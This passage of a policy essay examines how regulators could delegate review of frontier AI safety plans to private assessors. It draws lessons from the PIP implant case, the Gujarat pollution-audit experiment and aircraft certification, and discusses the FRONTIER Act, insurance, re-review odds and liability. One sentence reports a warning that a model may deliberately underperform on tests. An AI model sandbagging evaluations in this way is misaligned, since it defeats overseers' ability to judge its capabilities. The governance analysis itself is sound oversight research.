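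According to Brick Court Chambers' summary, the Court held that a notified body's role is to protect the device's end users, but that national law decides whether a negligent one must compensate them. National law must not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win. The same poor inspection could therefore leave a notified body owing large damages in one member state and nothing in another. German courts had twice rejected Schmitt's claim, while Medtech Insight's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) describes TÜV's experience in national courts generally as a nightmare.

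The fraud lasted so long partly because the rules did not require anyone to arrive unannounced or test an implant. A state inspector who made eight announced visits and read only the documents PIP offered would probably have missed it, just as the private certifier did. The rules also required a notified body to investigate thoroughly only if it had evidence of a problem, and a body that never looked at records or devices was unlikely to find any.

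Delegation probably made the weakness worse. PIP could choose its notified body, and a body that insisted on surprise visits risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor. The ruling does not establish that TÜV held back for this reason. Two months after the judgment, the EU adopted a new medical device regulation that still lets notified bodies certify devices but requires them to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

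An assessor of AI safety plans could fail in the same way if it relies on what the developer chooses to show it. A company that wanted to mislead the assessor could submit a flawless plan and an account of its tests that differs from the one its engineers use.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the only real experiment among the four cases. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in its water and air.

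The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

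The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
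- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Incentives.** In the second year the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the back-check reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of back-check readings for that pollutant. They averaged these scores separately for water and for air, and then took the mean of the two:

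Overall score = (water score + air score) / 2

A score of zero meant the auditor matched the back-checks, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

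The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The same audit firms reported differently under different rules, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations.

The average fell because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants responded to honest reports because they had the most reason to fear them. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was over the limit but under one and a half times it.

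Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four parts mattered most, because the treated plants got all four. They found some evidence that the accuracy payments helped, since reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when those payments began. They also warned that two years may be too short to see whether auditors and back-checkers would start to collude.

Letting companies hire their own examiners, a common form of delegation, clearly caused much of the false reporting in this case. The regulator also had failings. Manufacturers complained that it had never done anything with the audit reports, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), and in 2010 the High Court ordered it to use them. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to base enforcement on.

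Gujarat has since adopted part of the experiment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator's 2015 guidelines require random assignment of auditors. India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* notes that the ministry wants these audits to supplement official monitoring, not replace it. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that the rules leave gaps in transparency and in the division of authority.

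### How well each hazard can be measured

The Gujarat results are the most encouraging of the four, but they depend on two people being able to measure the hazard separately and compare their results. This is harder to do with the other hazards.

| What the delegate examines | What a second examiner can check | When a mistake is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| A factory's emissions | The concentration of a named pollutant at the same outlet | Within days |
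| A finished aircraft | Whether it matches the approved design | At the next inspection, or in service |
| A breast implant | Whether the gel is the approved one | At a laboratory test, otherwise after years of use |
| A new medical device under a 510(k) | The comparison with a device already on sale | After sale, through injuries or recalls |
| A new aircraft design | The assumptions about faults and pilots | Sometimes only in an accident |
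| A frontier AI safety plan | The thresholds, tests and safeguards | Perhaps only in a catastrophe |

Some parts of a safety plan belong near the top of the table. A second laboratory can repeat a fixed cyber test on the same version of a model, and a back-check can expose an assessor who invented a score. A reviewer could use version control and access logs to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

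Back-checks are harder to rely on when the tests themselves are in question. A back-check in Gujarat used the same standard method as the audit, so the researchers could treat its result as the truth. A second assessor of an AI model may give it a higher score than an honest first assessor did because the second is better at drawing out the model's abilities, as the government testers were in ARI's story about Unicorn. A bonus for matching the second result would then reward assessors for copying one another's methods, including the bad ones.

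Auditors in Gujarat also had legal limits to measure against, such as 150 milligrams of suspended particles per cubic metre of air. There is no agreed number for an acceptable chance of catastrophe from AI, and an assessor has to judge whether a plan's thresholds are in the right place. The FAA faced a similar question over MCAS, whose design relied on an assumption about how pilots would react. The aviation record is least reassuring on this kind of judgement, even though aircraft regulators had decades of accidents to learn from.

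Scale also limits the analogy. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, so random assignment was meaningful and a firm could bear to lose one client. With five very large AI developers, three assessors and ten scheduled reports a year, a 20% back-check would cover two reports. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an examiner needs time to learn a client's business, and an AI assessor certainly would. They add that an examiner's reputation matters more in a concentrated market, but that American experience suggests reputation is not enough without official oversight.

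### Why the success rates cannot be compared

The four schemes cannot be ranked by how often the delegate made the right decision, because the cases that reached each delegate were too different.

The FDA's guidance on the American device programme, *510(k) Third-Party Review Program*, indicates that the agency decides which types of device are eligible. Manufacturers then decide whether to take part. Both choices probably favour simple devices, so the faster clearance and 96% agreement rate may reflect easy files as much as good reviewers. A voluntary scheme for AI developers would have the same bias, because the developers most confident in their plans would submit them first.

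In aviation, the bias is in the opposite direction. The FAA took certification back when Boeing's record was poor and returned it when the record improved. A simple count of defects would therefore make the FAA look like the worse certifier, because it was in charge during the bad years. Having the FAA and Boeing certify aircraft in alternating weeks avoided most of this problem, but only for aircraft that the FAA already thought fit for a trial.

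PIP is known because its fraud came to light, so it can't be used to estimate how many other certificates were sound or how many concealed undiscovered fraud. The Gujarat experiment dealt with selection best, through random assignment. But about 30% of its plants filed no audit in a given year, and the researchers had evidence that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants avoided filing. They therefore measured emissions at plants whether or not the plants had filed.

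Even a fair comparison would need far more approvals than there will be for frontier AI. If a delegate approved 50 safety plans and each carried an independent 6% chance of catastrophe, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that no catastrophe followed. Ten approvals would have about the same chance of a clean record even if each carried a 26% risk.

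## Supervising delegates and holding them to account

A regulator will see too few frontier AI approvals to judge a delegate by its results, so it has to judge the delegate by its methods. It can do that at several points, from when it writes the criteria, before a plan arrives, to when an approval ends.

### Written criteria and licences

If the regulator doesn't write down what a plan must show, each assessor will decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Criteria can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to cover too little to change employers' behaviour.

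Fixed tests and passing scores leave a private delegate little discretion, which helps a scheme survive in court but can make the testing less reliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should choose their own metrics and methods. It warns that developers may tune a model to tests they know, and that a model may deliberately underperform. A regulator could keep most of the legal and testing benefits by letting assessors add tests but never drop or soften the required ones.

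Licensing keeps out firms that lack expertise or have ties to developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would also have to report their funding sources and check their own staff for such ties. Supporters expect the threat of losing a licence to keep assessors honest. Scholl doubts this in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000, and governments have spared large accounting firms because so few would remain. For the same reason, a regulator with three licensed assessors would hesitate to revoke a licence. It therefore also needs smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on assessing one type of risk.

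Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. If there are only a few assessors, the regulator could probably oversee them itself, which would avoid adding another delegate to supervise.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A competent assessor may still go easy on the developer that hired it. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an annual auditor's pay may not depend on its findings, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The bill does not set these limits for IVOs, and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules.

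Brundage and colleagues think a ban on paying for results is too weak, because an assessor may still fear losing the next contract if its report is harsh. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share of an audit firm's annual fees at 10% or 15%. At 15%, a firm would need at least seven clients of equal size, but there may be only five very large developers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI might need a higher cap, or auditors with other sources of income.

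Scholl points out that credit-rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis. If an agency refused to give a package of loans the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant agency. Strict agencies would have lost business at once, while the penalties for lax ones came about a decade later and never threatened their survival.

The developer can pay for an assessment without choosing who does it. Miles Brundage, whose auditing institute AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models, has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Two other proposals would pool the money:

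- An article in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry association. No assessor would then depend on a single company's fee, but the association might have influence over the fund.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. An industry fee would pay for it, but only developers that opted in would take part, and those with the weakest plans would have the least reason to join.

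The safest arrangement is for the regulator to assign assessors and fund them through a compulsory levy, much as auditors in the Gujarat experiment were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool. Each assignment could last three years, to give the assessor time to learn how the company works. It could also be non-renewable, so that the assessor would not risk losing a renewal by being strict.

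### Insurance instead of hired assessors

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)'s *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also argues that IVOs have a financial reason to go easy on the developers that choose and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurers judging the risk have their own capital at stake.

Insurers compete for clients, but an insurer that covers a reckless developer pays for the resulting harm. It therefore has reason to inspect the developer before selling a policy, charge more if the safeguards are weak, and turn away the worst applicants. An IVO may also lose a client if it is too strict, but the FRONTIER Act would shield it from most of the cost of being too lenient.

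Trout (2026), who works for a company that insures AI risks, defends insurers as private regulators in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. His best example is nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000.

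Sceptics respond by citing the record of cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers will price AI policies in a way that makes developers safer. Trout concedes that an insurer sometimes saves more by hiring lawyers than by improving safety. After some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings could have served as evidence of negligence.

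Insurers may also know too little about what they are covering. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature without solving that problem. An insurer of frontier developers would probably need its own expert assessors, so LawAI's proposal mainly changes who hires them.

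The size of the possible losses is a harder problem. If a policy pays at most $2 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a model causes $2 billion of damage or $200 billion, so it will base its price and inspections on a $2 billion loss. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for lawsuits over harms far smaller than the catastrophes experts fear.

Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Each company would then have a stake in its rivals' safety. But if the law required this insurance before deployment, a group of competitors could keep a newcomer off the market, which is close to what the Supreme Court condemned in *Carter Coal*. Trout's fallback, a pool that commercial insurers would run under a government mandate, avoids most of that problem.

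Compulsory insurance would also need a change in liability law. According to an essay in Noema, developers are now liable only if victims can prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm. Frontier AI has few such precautions, and insurance covers only what the developer would owe. The Institute for Law & AI favours stronger liability. Its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy draft, argues that liability rises automatically with risk and leaves developers to find the cheapest way to reduce that risk.

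Supporters of IVOs reply that the federal mandate in the FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification into a profession (Fortune, 2026). That might improve the assessors' skills, but it would not change who hires them. LawAI is right about the conflict of interest, but having the regulator assign assessors removes it more directly than insurance does. Insurance would be a useful addition for losses that an insurer could pay.

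### Access, written reasons and ratification

An independent assessor can still approve a bad plan if it sees only what the developer shows it, as the certifier of PIP's breast implants did. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Developers could impose reasonable security rules if these were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so the regulator would know about it.

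Assessors learn little from interviewing employees who are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A statute could prevent such disputes by stating what employees may tell a licensed assessor and forbidding retaliation.

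A developer that cooperates with an audit can still hide things from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now. Every approval therefore depends partly on the developer's honesty, and the law needs penalties for lying to an assessor.

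The assessor should give its reasons in writing, because the regulator can't check a verdict given without them. The report should describe the methods well enough for someone else to repeat them. It should also record the developer's objections and the assessor's answers, so readers can see whether pressure from the developer changed the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, a senior person at the IVO must sign each report and certify that it is accurate and that the IVO has no conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that a similar signature rule has improved financial audits.

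Ratification makes a public official answerable for the result. The Constitution may require little more than a signature, but a statute can also require the official to explain in writing which of the assessor's findings the regulator checked, which it took on trust, and why the plan meets the legal standard. An official who had not studied the file would find that explanation hard to write.

### How many approvals to re-review

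Re-review catches the mistakes and favouritism that survive the earlier controls. To save staff, a regulator might re-review a random sample of approvals. Suppose it selects each approval independently with probability *p*, and a re-review always finds a defect if there is one. Each defective approval then escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *k* defective approvals, they all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

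1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 5, this gives 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. With only one defective approval, it is 20%.

Checking a sample of reports works well for a regulator of hundreds of factories because a careless auditor produces many bad reports, and finding one exposes the auditor. If there are only five developers and ten plans a year, there may be only one bad approval, and it may be a consequential one. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad approval, the regulator must re-review 45% of approvals if five are bad and 95% if only one is.

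The 67% figure also makes re-review look more effective than it is, because it is only the chance of catching at least one of the five defects. The chance of catching all five is about three in 10,000. On average, the regulator would catch one and miss four, though it could go back through the assessor's other work after finding the first. No real re-review is perfect, either. If it finds a defect only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of five falls from 67% to 41%, and the chance of catching a single defect falls from 20% to 10%.

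The regulator should therefore re-review every plan and repeat a random sample of the tests behind each one. A plan may rest on dozens of test results. If an assessor has misreported twelve of them and the regulator repeats each test with probability 0.2, the chance of finding at least one false result is 93%. Repeating tests can catch invented scores, but it won't show whether a threshold is in the right place, so examiners must study the thresholds in every plan.

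### Expiry and revocation

A correct approval can be out of date within a month because developers change their models often, sometimes without changing the name. Brundage and colleagues recommend certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and that lapse or go back for review when one of those conditions changes materially. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. Until there is, a fixed end date is a crude but useful backstop, with revocation for dangers that cannot wait until then.

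An expiry date on an interim approval has little effect if the regulator can keep granting new ones. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency provisions, the Secretary of Commerce may not follow a provisional order with another against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. An AI statute could likewise allow only one interim approval for each version of a plan.

### When a court can review the decision

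A developer challenging a refusal, or a citizen challenging an approval, needs a decision that a court will review. American courts mostly review federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, and usually only if the agency's action is final. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

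In version A, the regulator's own decision meets that test, and the delegate's advice becomes part of the record the court examines. The same is true of the regulator's approval in version B. If a delegate refuses a plan in version B, the developer should ask the regulator to override the refusal and sue if it declines or takes unreasonably long.

Version C is harder to challenge because a private assessor is not an agency and an interim approval is not a final decision. A citizen could ask the regulator to revoke the approval and sue if it refused, but courts usually do not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A developer could therefore deploy a model for the 89 days before the regulator decides, under an approval that perhaps no court would review except on constitutional grounds.

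Under version D, silence may leave courts with no decision to review. In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit refused to review electricity rates that had taken effect because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission was deadlocked two to two. Congress made such deadlocks reviewable in 2018.

An AI statute can close these gaps by treating interim approvals and approvals by silence as the regulator's own final action. It can also let people petition for revocation, with a deadline for the answer. But Congress cannot waive the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury, and most members of the public would still lack one.

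Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's report has no binding effect, so a court would have little to review. The bill also restricts review of the Secretary's emergency orders. Apart from constitutional claims, no court may hear a challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days instead, no court may ever decide whether the facts justified it. A final order goes to the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days and may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

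### What the public can see

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish each regular IVO report with redactions. The government also receives supplemental reports, which an IVO files when an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and the IVO's opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate, but the Act does not require either to be published. The public could therefore read that an IVO had recommended stronger cyber tests without learning that the developer had refused to run them.

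People usually obtain such documents through a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The bill exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives from FOIA. The Act already protects trade secrets and classified information, and requires agencies to release the other parts of a document if they can safely separate them. The new exemption therefore matters most for material that is not secret, such as a finding that would be embarrassing but harmless to release.

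There is a reasonable case for some extra protection, because IVOs may write more frankly if their drafts and notes stay private, and an official could release several individually harmless documents that together reveal a weakness. But under the bill, the developer makes the first redactions, and only federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review them. A better rule would require publication of redacted supplemental reports and IVO opinions, and let anyone request a review of the redactions.

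### Who is liable for a bad assessment

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk of that model. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The IVO would therefore not be liable for property damage from such a risk, even if its careless assessment contributed to $1 billion of damage.

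The exception is also narrow. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the good. Victims must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and they cannot demand the IVO's documents until it has had a chance to ask for dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. If an IVO forgot to run a biological test and two hundred people died, their families would almost certainly recover nothing from it.

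The immunity does not seem to cover claims by the developer. A company that lost sales after a harsh report could still sue for breach of contract or defamation, because its loss did not come from a catastrophe. An IVO would then face more legal risk for being too strict than for being too lenient. Having the regulator assign IVOs would not fix this, so the bill should protect honest unfavourable findings too.

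Victims would have little chance of winning a suit against the regulator either. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court barred claims that the FAA had been negligent in certifying aircraft through spot checks, because the agency's choice of how much to check was a matter of policy. The developer remains liable under the FRONTIER Act, but it might be insolvent after a catastrophe.

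Some protection from liability is still sensible. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has between 21 and 50 employees, according to Brundage and colleagues, and a group that small could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Without any protection, good assessors might refuse the work. Brundage and colleagues favour a safe harbour that depends on following established best practice and doesn't leave victims uncompensated. Congress could move closer to such a safe harbour by capping an assessor's liability, excluding gross negligence from the immunity and requiring assessors to carry insurance, as European notified bodies must.

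### Version C redesigned

The redesign below keeps most of version C's speed but requires a named official to sign twice. The department head appoints this official. The first signature allows temporary deployment, and the second ratifies the plan.

| Day | What happens | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The developer files its plan, and the regulator assigns an assessor whom a levy pays | The developer can complain to the official |
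| **30** | The assessor sends a signed report to the official and the developer | The official may decide without it |
| **37** | The official grants or refuses interim approval in writing | The developer may not deploy |
| **38** | With interim approval, the developer may deploy but may not publish the weights | |
| **100** | Examiners finish their re-review and send the developer a draft | The deadline of day 120 still applies |
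| **110** | The developer answers the draft | The official decides without an answer |
| **120** | The official ratifies or rejects the plan, with published reasons | The interim approval expires, and the developer withdraws the model |

If the assessor recommends refusal, the official can still grant interim approval on day 37. The official can revoke an approval at any time with immediate effect, but must then offer the developer a hearing within ten days. Under the statute, both signatures are final agency action, so a court can review either. A ratified plan needs renewal after a year, or sooner if the developer changes it materially.

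Automatic expiry is hard on a developer with a sound plan when the regulator is late. The official could therefore grant one 30-day extension, but only by publishing reasons and stating that the re-review has found no serious danger. The official could not grant another extension or a second interim approval for the same version of the plan.

Under the redesign, the developer can deploy on day 38 instead of day 31, which gives it 82 days before the regulator's deadline instead of the 89 it would have had under version C. A developer that wants to publish its weights gains nothing, because it must wait for the second signature.

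Any estimate of the staff needed is rough and depends on assumptions. Suppose five developers each file two plans or major revisions a year. For each file, three examiners spend a week preparing the first decision, and six spend ten weeks on the re-review. That is 63 weeks of work per file, or 630 a year. If each examiner works 45 weeks a year, the regulator needs 14 of them, plus lawyers, security staff and people to supervise the assessors. Re-reviewing only one file in five would take three or four examiners, so re-reviewing every file takes about 11 more.

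Fourteen is an average, and developers often release models around the same time. If all five developers filed in the same month, the re-reviews alone would occupy 30 examiners at once. At an assumed $400,000 each for pay and overheads, they would cost $12 million a year, excluding computing. Congress could afford that, though it is most of CAISI's current budget of $15 million. Hiring the examiners may be harder than funding them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI safety, and the private assessors would recruit from the same group.
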